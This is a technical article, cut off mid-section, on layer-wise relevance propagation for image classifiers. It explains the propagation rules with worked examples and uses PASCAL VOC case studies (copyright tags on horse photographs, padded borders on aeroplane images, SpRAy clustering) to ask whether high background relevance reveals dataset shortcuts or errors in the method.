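# Background Relevance in Layer-wise Relevance Propagation: Dataset Correlation or Method Error

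## How relevance propagation scores pixels and why a background can score high

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) explains individual decisions of an image classifier. It takes the classifier's score for one class and passes it backwards through the layers, dividing it among the input pixels. Each pixel's share is its relevance, and an image of these values is called an attribution map or heatmap. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced the method in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* so that a human expert could check what a classification is based on. Researchers have since adapted LRP to other architectures, including transformers. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, derived rules for a transformer's attention layers.

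LRP sometimes assigns the most relevance to the background instead of the object. Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015), in *Analyzing Classifiers*, applied LRP to two classifiers trained on the class "boat". Most of the relevance lay on the boat for a deep neural network, but on the water below it for a Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of model that pools statistics of small image patches. They concluded that the Fisher vector model recognises the context and would probably fail on boats out of the water.

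That conclusion is plausible, since boats in photographs are usually on water. But it assumes both that relevance on the water means the model uses the water, and that the model does so because water and boats appear together in the training set. Either assumption can be wrong, and seeing how requires knowing how LRP computes relevance scores.

### From the class score back to the pixels

A neural network classifies an image in a forward pass. Neuron $j$ in some layer receives the activations $x_i$ of the neurons below it and multiplies each by a weight $w_{ij}$. The product

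$$z_{ij} = w_{ij}\,x_i$$

is the contribution of neuron $i$ to neuron $j$. Neuron $j$ adds up its contributions and a constant, the bias $b_j$, to get $z_j = \sum_i z_{ij} + b_j$. It then applies a non-linear function, often the rectifier $\max(0, z_j)$ (ReLU), and passes the result upwards. The last layer yields one score per class, the logit, before a final step turns the logits into probabilities.

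LRP starts from one of these logits, usually that of the predicted class. Fraunhofer HHI's *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, a short description by the group that co-developed the method, points out that any possible class will do, so one image has as many maps as the model has classes. The chosen logit becomes the relevance of its output neuron. That neuron divides its relevance among its inputs, sending an amount $R_{i \leftarrow j}$ to input $i$. A neuron in a middle layer usually feeds several neurons above it, so it adds up what it gets from all of them,

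$$R_i = \sum_j R_{i \leftarrow j},$$

and divides the sum among its own inputs in turn. The procedure ends at the pixels. The whole computation takes about as long as one ordinary backward pass through the network, according to Samek, Arras and colleagues, in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, a chapter by several of the method's developers.

The defining constraint is conservation. Each neuron gives away as much relevance as it received, so the total stays the same from layer to layer:

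$$f(x) = \dots = \sum_j R_j^{(l+1)} = \sum_i R_i^{(l)} = \dots = \sum_p R_p^{(1)},$$

where $f(x)$ is the logit and $p$ runs over the pixels. This gives relevance a unit. If the logit for "boat" is 3, the map splits 3 logit points among the pixels, with positive values for evidence in favour of the class and negative values for evidence against it. It also makes relevance a fixed budget. Whatever a rule takes away from the object has to turn up somewhere else, and in a photograph somewhere else is mostly background.

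In practice, propagation loses a little relevance to biases, which contribute to $z_j$ but do not belong to any pixel. If a rule assigns the bias $b_j$ its share, the inputs of neuron $j$ together receive only $R_j(1 - b_j/z_j)$. One can redistribute the remainder among the inputs or discard it.

More important for the question of backgrounds, a map can satisfy conservation and still put relevance in the wrong place. Bach and colleagues give a counterexample in the paper that introduced LRP. They divide a linear classifier's output among its inputs in proportion to the absolute size of each input's contribution. The shares add up to the output, but they all have the same sign, so even inputs that lowered the score are counted as evidence for the class. Achtibat and colleagues make the general point that many decompositions satisfy conservation, and that a faithful one must also approximate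 how the function behaves.

### The rules, and one neuron worked by hand

A propagation rule is the formula for $R_{i \leftarrow j}$. The basic one, LRP-0, divides relevance in proportion to the contributions:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\,R_j .$$

When positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, $z_j$ is close to zero and the shares can grow without bound. LRP-ε guards against this with a constant $\epsilon > 0$ in the denominator:

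$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\,R_j .$$

The constant absorbs some relevance, most of it where the evidence is weak or contradictory. Conservation then holds only approximately.

LRP-αβ treats positive and negative contributions separately. Write $z_{ij}^+$ for the positive part of a contribution and $z_{ij}^-$ for the negative part, and $z_j^+$ and $z_j^-$ for their sums over the inputs (and the bias, if the neuron has one). Input $i$ then holds a share $s_{ij}^+ = z_{ij}^+ / z_j^+$ of everything that pushed the neuron up and a share $s_{ij}^- = z_{ij}^- / z_j^-$ of everything that pushed it down. The rule weights the first share by $\alpha$ and subtracts the second, weighted by $\beta$:

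$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \alpha\, s_{ij}^+ R_j - \beta\, s_{ij}^- R_j , \qquad \alpha - \beta = 1 .$$

With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, the negative contributions drop out; this special case is also called the $z^+$ rule. The original paper puts a plus before $\beta$, where later authors put a minus, and requires $\alpha + \beta = 1$. What later authors call $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ is therefore $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = -1$ in the original paper. Its example, $\alpha = \beta = 1/2$, lies outside the range that later authors use. For a neuron with positive relevance, these values give positive relevance even to inputs that lowered the neuron's activation.

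LRP-γ, finally, keeps both signs and favours the positive one by an adjustable amount:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{x_i\,(w_{ij} + \gamma w_{ij}^+)}{\sum_{i'} x_{i'}\,(w_{i'j} + \gamma w_{i'j}^+)}\,R_j .$$

At $\gamma = 0$, LRP-γ is the same as LRP-0 for a neuron without bias. As $\gamma$ goes to infinity, it approaches LRP-αβ with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, provided the activations are not negative.

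A single neuron can show how these choices affect the background's relevance. Suppose the output neuron for "boat" has three inputs and no bias. The boat contributes +4, and the background contributes +1 from a patch of water and −2 from a patch of shoreline. The output is 3, so the inputs share 3 points of relevance.

| Rule | Boat | Water | Shoreline | Background total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 4 | 1 | −2 | −1 |
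| LRP-ε, ε = 1 | 3 | 0.75 | −1.5 | −0.75 |
| LRP-γ, γ = 1 | 3 | 0.75 | −0.75 | 0 |
| LRP-αβ, α = 1, β = 0 | 2.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| LRP-αβ, α = 2, β = 1 | 4.8 | 1.2 | −3 | −1.8 |

For $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$ the arithmetic runs as follows. The positive contributions add up to 5, so the boat gets 4/5 of 3 and the water gets 1/5 of 3. For $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ the same two shares double to 4.8 and 1.2, and the shoreline, as the only negative input, takes the whole of −3. (The value ε = 1 is far larger than one would normally choose next to an output of 3. It makes the leak visible: the shares add up to 2.25.)

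The background totals in the last column do not always match the background's effect on the neuron's output. Setting both background patches to zero would raise the output from 3 to 4, so the background as a whole lowers the class score by 1, and LRP-0 assigns it exactly −1. The rule with $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$ assigns the same background 0.6. This positive value has a real basis, since the water does raise the score and the rule leaves out the shoreline by design. But anyone who sums this rule's relevance over the background and reads the total as a net effect will get the sign wrong. LRP-γ gives results between these two. Its background total here is $3(\gamma - 1)/(3 + 5\gamma)$, which is negative for $\gamma$ below 1 and positive above it.

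Processing after the backward pass can also change the background's score. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) take the absolute value of every pixel's relevance before measuring how much falls in a region, because they want a general measure of importance regardless of class. In the example, this would change LRP-0's background total from −1 to 3, compared with 4 for the boat. The new total fairly reflects how much the background patches matter individually, but it no longer shows whether they count for or against the class.

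LRP on deep networks usually uses a composite, which assigns different rules to different layers. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019), for instance, uses LRP-ε near the output, LRP-γ in the middle layers and, near the input, a rule called $z^B$ that accounts for the lowest and highest values a pixel can have. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) describes another composite, with LRP-0 in the fully connected layers and LRP-αβ in the convolutional layers. A variant adds a flat rule in the lowest layers. This rule splits each neuron's relevance evenly among all its inputs, whatever they contributed. Applied to the neuron above, it would give each of the three inputs 1 point, so the background would get 2 of the 3 points.

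The case for composites is partly practical. Samek and colleagues explain that LRP-0 closely follows the network's gradient, which becomes noisy in deep networks, so they would reserve LRP-0 for the topmost layers. In the convolutional layers, it is hard to separate the positive and negative effects of each pixel, and favouring positive contributions gives smoother maps. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in their survey of attribution methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, say that maps from composites match the model's behaviour better than maps from any single rule.

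No setting has worked best on every network. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) reports that $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ worked well on CaffeNet, while $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$ was more stable on the deeper GoogleNet. Samek and colleagues suggest first trying $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$, the setting that flipped the sign of the background in the example, in every hidden layer of an unfamiliar ReLU network because it has no parameter left to tune. They also find it somewhat unselective on typical image classifiers.

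### Three questions about the water

Suppose, then, that a map for "boat" is bright on the water. There are three separate things one might want to know.

1. Does the model's output depend on the background? This is a fact about the trained model and the image. To find out, one changes the water and computes the logit again.
2. Is the background correlated with the label in the training data? This is a fact about the dataset. One can settle it by counting how often water appears with boats and how often with other things, without running any model.
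3. Does the map match the dependence? This is a fact about LRP, with a particular rule, on a particular network. One can judge it only by comparing the map with an independent answer about the model's output.

Much of the confusion over background relevance comes from terms that mix these up, and "spurious correlation" is the worst of them. In statistics it usually means a correlation that is not causal. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) gives the example of the tide and the brightness of the night. Neither causes the other, since the phase of the moon explains both, but the link is stable enough to be useful. A classifier is harmed when a link breaks, so here a spurious correlation means a link between a feature and the label that holds in the training data but not where the model will be used. For example, water is a spurious sign of a boat if the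 camera will be used in a dry dock, but a good one if it will be used in a harbour.

A shortcut is a model's decision strategy that relies on a spurious correlation in the data. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) builds its taxonomy on this connection. Researchers also call shortcuts Clever Hans strategies, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language. Looking for shortcuts remains one of the main uses of LRP. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) applies LRP to images that all have a watermark in one corner, where only the watermark's transparency varies with the class.

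Faithfulness is the degree to which an attribution map matches how the model's output depends on its input. For Samek and colleagues, a faithful map must highlight the features the model uses, so disturbing those features should harm the prediction. Relevance without a matching dependence in the model is a method error. Neither definition involves the training data. If a model uses water as a shortcut for recognizing boats, a map that accurately shows this is faithful, while one that puts all relevance on the boat is unfaithful even if it looks reassuring.

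Faithful background relevance doesn't necessarily mean that the model is flawed. Bach and colleagues found this with handwritten digits in the paper that introduced LRP. The gap at the top of a "4" received strong positive relevance for the class "4", because a stroke across the gap would make a "9". To check such cases, they inverted the most relevant pixels outside the digit in test images of threes and fours, about a thousand of each. The score for the correct digit fell fast, and a "3" turned into an "8". The blank pixels therefore affected the output, for a reason that applies to any other "3". For the same reason, Bach and colleagues warn against grading a relevance map by how well it stays inside the object's outline. They also noted that blue sky in photographs seemed to contribute to the class "aeroplane", which is closer to the case of the boat.

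### Candidate explanations

Leaving aside backgrounds that properly belong to the class, at least five mechanisms can put high relevance on the water.

- The model has learned a shortcut. Water went with boats in the training data, the output depends on it, and the map is right.
- The water is a suppressor: a feature that is statistically independent of the label but helps the model remove noise from features that are not. The output depends on the water and the map is again right, but nobody will find a correlation with the label in the dataset.
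- Relevance follows pixel values or edges. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, recall that in networks built only from linear layers, ReLU and max-pooling, LRP-0 equals the gradient times the input, so of two pixels with the same gradient the one with the larger value gets more relevance. Glittering water might score high for its salience, that is, for how strongly it stands out through brightness or edges.
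- The backward pass loses information from later layers. Under some rules, the $z^+$ rule among them, the map hardly depends on the layers that decide between the classes, and the water may be bright for "boat" and for "dog" alike.
- Relevance spills over from the object because the spatial resolution is coarse. The map has the right source and the wrong position.

The last mechanism appears in the original paper, where Bach and colleagues tested a classifier of local features on drawings of polygons and circles. Its larger features covered squares 36 pixels wide, and the method spread each feature's relevance evenly over its square, so pixels just outside a shape took on the shape's score. A flat rule in the lowest layers of a neural network has a similar effect.

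The pixel-value and lost-layer mechanisms are related and sometimes hard to tell apart by eye. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) covers methods that modify the backward pass, including the LRP family. It reports that these methods often produce nearly identical heatmaps before and after the model's weights are randomised, and that a plain edge detector can produce something similar. Clark and colleagues suggest that a feature might also receive relevance because it never occurred in training.

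### Why the map alone cannot decide

Bright water in a relevance map is compatible with every item on that list, and a small example shows part of the reason. The earlier neuron, with contributions of +4, +1 and −2, received scores of 2.4, 0.6 and 0 under the rule $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$. A second neuron whose inputs contribute exactly 2.4, 0.6 and 0 has the same output, 3, and receives the same scores under this rule. Although the two maps are identical, removing the background (the last two inputs) raises the first neuron's output to 4 and lowers the second's to 2.4.

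With two layers, even a background that has no influence on the output can receive relevance. Let $o$ and $b$ be the non-negative activations of the object and the background. Two hidden neurons compute $h_1 = o + b$ and $h_2 = b$, and the output is $h_1 - h_2$. This always equals $o$, so the background cannot change it. With $o = 3$ and $b = 1$, the output is 3. The rule $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$ leaves out the negative contribution of $h_2$ and assigns all the relevance to $h_1$, which divides it between object and background in the ratio 3 to 1. The object receives 2.25 and the background 0.75, a quarter of the total. LRP-0 instead assigns 4 to $h_1$ and −1 to $h_2$, so the background receives +1 through $h_1$ and −1 through $h_2$, for a total of zero, as it should. Sarpong and Commey state more generally that, under certain rules, an input can receive relevance even if the model's output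 does not formally depend on it.

LRP-0 gets everything right in these toy cases, but in a deep network it follows a gradient that can be very noisy. Even a perfect account of what the model depends on would leave the second question open. LRP takes the trained weights and one image as input, so the training data affect the map only through the weights. A model may rely on the water because water predicted boats or because it helped remove noise from another signal. Sarpong and Commey also warn against reading attributions as causal effects, meaning the change in the prediction if someone intervened on a feature. Most methods support that reading only under assumptions about how the data arose, and people rarely state them.

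Finding a correlation in the dataset afterwards does not prove that the map detected a shortcut either. Nearly all the boats in a dataset may be on water, but this does not establish why the water is bright in the map. Clark and colleagues raise this objection about a photographer's watermark on pictures of horses. The watermark was bright in the map and correlated with the class, but the correlation may not explain the brightness, since a watermark is also highly salient. Both mechanisms can also operate together. A model may rely on the water while the map is bright there mainly because water glitters, in which case the map would look much the same for a model that had learned to ignore the water.

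## Dataset flaws found through background relevance

The best-known evidence that background relevance can expose a dataset flaw comes from PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs with 20 object classes and a bounding box around each object. In *Analyzing Classifiers*, a 2016 conference paper, Lapuschkin, Binder and colleagues compared the relevance maps of two classifiers on these photographs. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) returned to the same two models, edited some of the images and searched whole classes for unusual maps. Both are early studies of models that are long out of date, but they still matter because they did more than inspect maps, and those additional steps provide most of the support for their findings.

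### Two classifiers and one ratio

The Fisher vector classifier takes thousands of small overlapping patches from an image and describes the edges in each one with a fixed formula, SIFT. It compares these descriptions with a vocabulary of 256 typical kinds of patch, which comes from the training images. Each kind is a bell-shaped distribution. The Fisher vector records how many of the image's patches fall near each kind, how far they lie from its centre on average, and how widely they scatter. A linear classifier for each class then turns this vector into a score. The pipeline repeats the calculation for three strips and four quarters of the image, so the classifier can also learn that a certain texture belongs at the bottom.

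The second model is CaffeNet, a convolutional network that had already learned from ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. Lapuschkin, Binder and colleagues trained it further on the 2012 edition of PASCAL VOC. They then ran LRP on both models and computed an outside-inside relevance ratio for each image:

$$\mu = \frac{m_{\text{out}}}{m_{\text{in}}}$$

Here $m_{\text{out}}$ is the average relevance of the positive pixels (those with relevance above zero) outside the bounding boxes of the class, and $m_{\text{in}}$ is the same average for the positive pixels inside them. If $\mu$ is 1, positive pixels carry as much relevance on average in the background as on the object. Because $\mu$ compares averages, a lot of the relevance can lie outside the boxes even when $\mu$ is low. For example, if $\mu$ is 0.28 and three quarters of the positive pixels lie outside the boxes, those pixels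 carry 46% of the positive relevance.

The table gives the ratio for seven classes, together with each model's average precision, a measure of classification performance in percent.

| Class | Precision, Fisher | Precision, network | Ratio, Fisher | Ratio, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boat | 70.9 | 77.2 | 1.08 | 0.28 |
| Aeroplane | 79.1 | 88.1 | 0.70 | 0.09 |
| Horse | 80.5 | 81.6 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
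| Sheep | 49.6 | 74.0 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Car | 81.0 | 86.3 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Chair | 51.9 | 51.0 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| Sofa | 49.3 | 49.5 | 0.58 | 0.61 |

Boats have the highest ratio of any class, but only for the Fisher model. Over all 20 classes, the ratio averages 0.43 for the Fisher model and 0.30 for the network, though the network's ratio is higher in eight classes, including chairs and sofas. Lapuschkin and colleagues attribute the chair and sofa results to the photographs, in which indoor furniture tends to appear together, so a chair's background often contains a sofa and a table.

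The individual boat maps are more informative than the average. In the Fisher model's maps, water has positive relevance, while boats below the horizon often have negative relevance because they cover water. People who block the view of the water also have strongly negative relevance, although people appear in almost a third of the boat photographs. So the Fisher model has not simply learned to treat whatever often appears with boats as evidence for them. In the network's maps, by contrast, people on boats often have positive relevance.

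Lapuschkin and colleagues also tested a photograph of a shipwreck on land. The Fisher model's map for "boat" showed strong evidence against the class, and the model predicted "aeroplane". The network's map still had positive relevance along the outline of the wreck. The Fisher model's result agrees with the earlier guess that it would fail on boats out of the water, but this is only one picture, and a wreck differs from an ordinary boat in more than its surroundings.

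### Limits of the ratio

Bounding boxes are a crude way to separate object from background. An aeroplane photographed at take-off lies diagonally in its box, so the sky in the corners counts as aeroplane and the ratio is too low. A box that leaves out part of the object can make the ratio too high. Ratios were higher on ImageNet than on PASCAL VOC, and Lapuschkin, Binder and colleagues looked at the images and found that many ImageNet boxes cover much less of the object.

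The ratio also leaves out negative relevance. In the example with a boat, water and shoreline, it would count the water's +1 but not the shoreline's −2, even though the background as a whole lowered the score.

A more basic limit is that the ratio assumes LRP is right. If a map misplaces relevance, $\mu$ reflects that error. Lapuschkin, Binder and colleagues checked their Fisher maps before using them. They replaced patch descriptions with random draws from the vocabulary, and the class score fell faster when they replaced the most relevant descriptions first than when they replaced them in random order. This shows that the maps contain some information about the model, but not that they divide relevance correctly between object and background, as $\mu$ requires.

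A difference in $\mu$ between the two models can come from the models themselves or from the propagation rules, because the two models needed different rules. For the maps in the 2019 study, Lapuschkin and colleagues used LRP-αβ with $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ throughout the network. For the Fisher model, they used LRP-ε down to the patches and then the flat rule from each patch to the pixels it covers.

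The flat rule causes relevance to spill over. Patches are 16 to 40 pixels wide, in images of at most 480 pixels on the longer side. A patch centred on the edge of a hull puts about half of its relevance on the water, even if only the hull mattered for the patch's description. Spilled relevance cannot land more than a patch's width away, and it keeps its sign. Spillover is therefore a poor explanation for the Fisher model's positive relevance on open water far from any boat, or right beside a boat whose own relevance is negative. It could well account for part of a smaller difference, such as 0.40 against 0.28 for horses.

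### The tag on the horse photographs

Horses are the more famous case, but their ratio of 0.40 is slightly below the Fisher model's average, so it would not have singled them out. The flaw showed up in individual maps. For one photograph of a horse, the Fisher model's map had almost all its relevance in the bottom-left corner, where a close look revealed a small copyright tag. The network's map of the same photograph had its relevance on the horse and rider.

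Lapuschkin and colleagues then went through the dataset and found that about a fifth of the horse images had such a tag at the bottom or bottom left. These images came from the same horse-themed online repository. The benchmark had been widely used for years without anyone noticing the tags. Test accuracy gave no warning because the test images had the tags too, and the two models scored within about one percentage point of each other on horses.

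The difference between the two maps suggests that LRP doesn't simply mark whatever stands out in a photograph, since both maps should then have been bright at the tag. However, the comparison is limited because the maps were made with different rules and the network received only the central 227 × 227 pixels of a smaller image, which had at most 256 pixels on its longer side. Small lettering in a corner would have been hard to make out and may have been partly missing.

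Lapuschkin and colleagues edited the images to find out whether either model uses the tags. When they removed the tag from a horse photograph, the Fisher model no longer recognised the horse. The relevance in the corner of its map disappeared, and the rest of the map did not change. The network's output and map hardly changed for the same edit, which suggests that the edit had not damaged the horse.

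They also tried the reverse, with an image of a sports car on a green meadow. The Fisher model correctly found no horse in the original image, but pasting in a tag changed its prediction from "car" to "horse". The meadow, a likely place for a horse, was in both versions, so the tag must have caused the change. Unlike cutting a tag out, pasting one in shows that the tag raises the score for "horse" even when the image contains no horse.

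These edits cover only individual pictures, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also compared each model's recall, the share of horse images it finds, on images with and without the tag. The Fisher model's recall was considerably higher on the tagged images, while the network's was about the same on both. This comparison would be weaker evidence without the edits, because photographs from a single repository may resemble each other in other ways.

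Such a comparison can also mislead. Both models seemed to do better on horse photographs that contained a show-jumping hurdle, but horses in mid-jump, seen from the front, also look tall and narrow, so the hurdle itself may not have been the cause. In the maps, the Fisher model's relevance lay on the hurdles and the network's on the horse and the rider's knees. From this, Lapuschkin and colleagues concluded that only the Fisher model uses hurdles. Unlike the conclusion about the tag, this one depends on the maps being right.

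The edits establish that the Fisher model depends on the tag, and the count establishes that the tag correlates with the label. Neither step relies on LRP, which contributed by showing where to look. The claim that the corner was bright *because* the model depended on the tag goes further, and Clark and colleagues dispute it based on a 2026 watermark experiment.

### Sorting the maps of a whole class

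Finding the tag depended on someone looking at the right corner of the right map. To make such discoveries less dependent on luck, Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which sorts all the maps of a class into groups so that a person has to inspect only a few examples. The method has five steps.

1. Compute an LRP map for every image of the class.
2. Shrink the maps to a common size. For PASCAL VOC, Lapuschkin and colleagues added up the relevance in a grid of 20 × 20 cells. Grids between 5 × 5 and 50 × 50 gave similar results.
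3. Link each map to the $k$ maps most similar to it, with $k = \log n$ for $n$ maps. Set $w_{ij} = 1$ if maps $i$ and $j$ are linked and 0 otherwise, and collect these values in a matrix $W$. With $D$ as the diagonal matrix of each map's number of links, compute the eigenvalues of $L = D - W$.
4. List the eigenvalues from the smallest upwards and look for a sudden jump, the eigengap. The number of eigenvalues before the jump suggests the number of groups. An ordinary clustering algorithm then assigns the maps to them.
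5. Inspect examples from each group, if useful with a two-dimensional plot that places similar maps close together.

The eigenvalues work as a count because $L$ has exactly one eigenvalue of zero for each group that has no links to the others. Take four maps that form two linked pairs. The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2, and the jump after the second indicates two groups. Now add a weak link, of weight 0.1, between one map of each pair. The eigenvalues become 0, 0.095, 2 and about 2.1. Strictly speaking there is now only one group, but the jump still comes after the second eigenvalue. Real data look more like this second case. (For PASCAL VOC, Lapuschkin and colleagues used a normalised version of $L$, which allows comparisons between classes of different sizes.)

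The first test of SpRAy used the horse images, for which the expected result was already known. For the Fisher model's maps, the eigenvalues jumped after the third and again after the fourth, and the analysis produced four groups. In one group, relevance lay on the horse and rider, and in another on hurdles and other riding equipment. In the other two it lay on the tag, with upright photographs in one group and wide photographs in the other. The tag maps probably formed two groups because SpRAy compares maps by position, and the tag ends up in a different place when photographs of different shapes are shrunk to the same square.

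Lapuschkin and colleagues ran the same analysis on the photographs and on the network's maps. In both cases the largest jump came after the first eigenvalue, which indicates a single group. So the tag groups did not arise merely because the tagged photographs look alike.

A group is only a possible shortcut, because errors in the LRP maps that SpRAy takes as input can also produce groups. If LRP wrongly highlighted a mark in the same corner of many images, for example, those maps would form a group too. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* points out that the original procedure also requires a lot of manual work on a dataset like ImageNet, and extends it to hundreds of classes and millions of images. It adds that shortcuts of this kind are hard to detect because they almost always appear alongside genuine signs of the class, which makes their influence on the model weaker than that of a trigger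 planted by an attacker.

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* found that SpRAy had trouble with complex features and with groups of very unequal size. The second weakness matters for detecting shortcuts because few images lack a strong one. Researchers still use SpRAy. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (2025) applies it to brain-scan classifiers, where a preprocessing step is the suspected source of the shortcut.

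### Aeroplanes and padded borders

Preprocessing also caused the flaw that SpRAy revealed in the network. For the class "aeroplane", the eigenvalues of the network's maps had unusually large jumps. One small group of maps had high relevance along the top and bottom edges of the image. Lapuschkin and colleagues had missed this when they inspected maps of all 20 classes by hand. The ratio did not reveal it either, since the network's ratio for aeroplanes, 0.09, is the lowest for any class in either model.

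The network accepts only square images. To make a photograph square, the preprocessing shrank its longer side to 256 pixels and filled the missing strips by repeating the border pixels. In photographs of aeroplanes in flight, the border pixels are mostly plain blue sky, so the strips became uniform blue bands. The correlation with the label arose partly during preprocessing, and someone who searched only the original photographs would not have seen the bands.

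Lapuschkin and colleagues suspected that the network had learned to associate uniform borders with aeroplanes. They tested this by making the images square in five other ways: mirroring the picture at its edge, cropping it, or filling the border strips with sky blue, a random uniform colour or random noise. On aeroplane images, each lowered the average score for "aeroplane" compared with repeating the border pixels. Of the three fills, noise lowered it most and sky blue least. With noise, the relevance at the borders disappeared while the centre of the map stayed almost the same.

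In the second experiment, Lapuschkin and colleagues gave the network all the test images *without* aeroplanes and again recorded its score for "aeroplane". Filling the strips with a suitable uniform colour raised the score, whereas mirroring, cropping and noise lowered it. Because the score could rise, this experiment is less open than the first to the objection that noise makes an image strange in general and might lower any score.

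They then split the images by shape. About 3,800 were wide and needed strips above and below, and about 900 were upright and needed strips at the sides. Uniform strips raised the score more in the wide images. This is consistent with the network having learned where sky usually appears in pictures of aeroplanes. It also fits the maps, where relevance at the left and right edges was weak.

Of the PASCAL VOC cases, this one has the most thorough test of the model's output. The test used several kinds of edit and two sets of images, and measured average effects rather than effects on single pictures. The case also shows that a shortcut need not dominate a model, since the network recognised aeroplanes mainly by the aeroplanes themselves, with a smaller contribution from the borders. Even so, Lapuschkin and colleagues warn that a camera pointed at the sky might produce many false alarms.

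### Context in segmentation and object detection

Some of the same researchers later studied this question in models that locate objects as well as name them. An object detector draws boxes around objects, and a segmentation model assigns a class to each pixel. An ordinary LRP map for such a model often just resembles the predicted box or outline. In *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations* (2023), Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues therefore broke the map down into the contributions of individual features inside the model.

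Their method builds on concept relevance propagation, which treats each channel of a convolutional layer as a concept. Like LRP, it starts from the class score of one detected box or from the scores of all pixels that the model assigns to the class. At a chosen layer, it sets the relevance of every channel but one to zero and continues down to the pixels, which produces a separate map for that channel. To find out what the channel stands for, one looks at the images in which it received the most relevance. In one segmentation of a horse, the relevance of a channel for vertical bars fell on a hurdle, the same kind of context that the Fisher model had used.

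Each channel then gets a context score from 0 to 1, which is the share of its positive relevance that falls outside the object's box or outline, averaged over several images. Unlike $\mu$, which compares per-pixel averages, this share also depends on how much of the image the object fills.

Dreyer and colleagues checked these scores on four models. They altered the background of 60 detections in eight ways, using grey, random colours and two kinds of noise, each at full and half strength, and measured how much each channel's relevance changed. As expected, channels with higher context scores generally changed more, with an average correlation of 69%. The scores differed from the measured changes by 16 to 20 percentage points, depending on the model. Context scores computed from activations instead of relevance correlated almost as well (65%) but were off by 36 to 48 points, because a channel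 can be active all over an image without contributing to the detection.

However, this check compares relevance only with changes in relevance and doesn't use the model's output. If LRP gave a channel relevance for a background that has no effect on the detection, altering the background would probably change that relevance too, and the channel would pass the check.

Other tests in the same paper do measure the model's output. Dreyer and colleagues noticed that frisbee detections relied on channels for dog features. When they removed the dog from one photograph and filled the gap, the detector missed the frisbee. They also set the dog channels to zero inside the model, without changing the images. This lowered the frisbee score by about 6% in images with a dog and had no significant effect in images without one.

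A similar experiment links the dependence to the training data, in which 97% of surfboards appear with a person but only 5% of people appear with a surfboard. If the detector learned to use context from these pairings, it should rely more on people to detect surfboards than on surfboards to detect people. Zeroing the person channels did lower the surfboard score more than zeroing the surfboard channels lowered the person score. In some images, zeroing three of the layer's 512 channels made the detector miss the surfboard.

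However, a single channel can respond to objects as well as background. Dreyer and colleagues found one that responds to wave-like textures in bed blankets, birds' feathers and the water around boats. Setting a channel to zero may therefore also remove evidence that lies on the object. For frisbees, the images without dogs largely rule this out, since the same intervention made no significant difference there. That comparison is harder for surfboards because so few of them appear without a person.

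## How pixel encoding and the choice of rule change background relevance

All of these maps depended on which numbers represent black and white and which propagation rule divides the relevance. Neither choice has anything to do with what the model learned, but either can move relevance between object and background without changing the model's output for the same picture.

### Why a pixel with value 0 receives nothing

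LRP-0 is the easiest rule to analyse because, as Sixt and colleagues recall from earlier papers, it equals the gradient times the input in networks of linear layers (convolutions included), ReLU and max-pooling. For every pixel or neuron $i$ with value $x_i$,

$$R_i = x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}.$$

The proof works downwards from the output. The equation holds at the logit because the relevance there is $f$, and the derivative of $f$ with respect to itself is 1. The proof then assumes that the equation holds for one layer, so that each neuron $j$ with activation $a_j$ has relevance $R_j = a_j\,\partial f/\partial a_j$. The step to the layer below depends on the neuron.

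- If neuron $j$ is active, ReLU leaves its sum unchanged and $a_j = z_j$. LRP-0 then sends input $i$ the amount $\frac{x_i w_{ij}}{z_j}\, z_j\, \frac{\partial f}{\partial a_j} = x_i w_{ij}\, \frac{\partial f}{\partial a_j}$. The sum $z_j$ cancels.
- If neuron $j$ is silent, $a_j = 0$. It has no relevance to pass on, and no gradient flows through it either.
- If $j$ is a max-pooling unit, LRP passes all its relevance to the largest input. The gradient also flows through that input alone.

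The total relevance that input $i$ receives from the neurons above it is $x_i$ times a sum of products of weights and derivatives. By the chain rule, that sum is $\partial f/\partial x_i$, so the equation also holds one layer down and eventually at the pixels. The argument still holds with biases, as long as the propagation discards their share of the relevance.

So a pixel with value 0 gets no relevance, however strongly the output would react to a change in it. The other rules from the one-neuron example share this property, since they all divide relevance according to $x_i w_{ij}$. Which pixels have the value 0 depends on the encoding convention. If black is 0 and white is 1, a black background gets no relevance under any of these rules. Many networks trained on ImageNet instead take images with the dataset's average colour subtracted. After the usual scaling, the red channel runs from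 about −2.1 for black to 2.2 for white, and pixels of average brightness get no relevance.

### Inverting the colours

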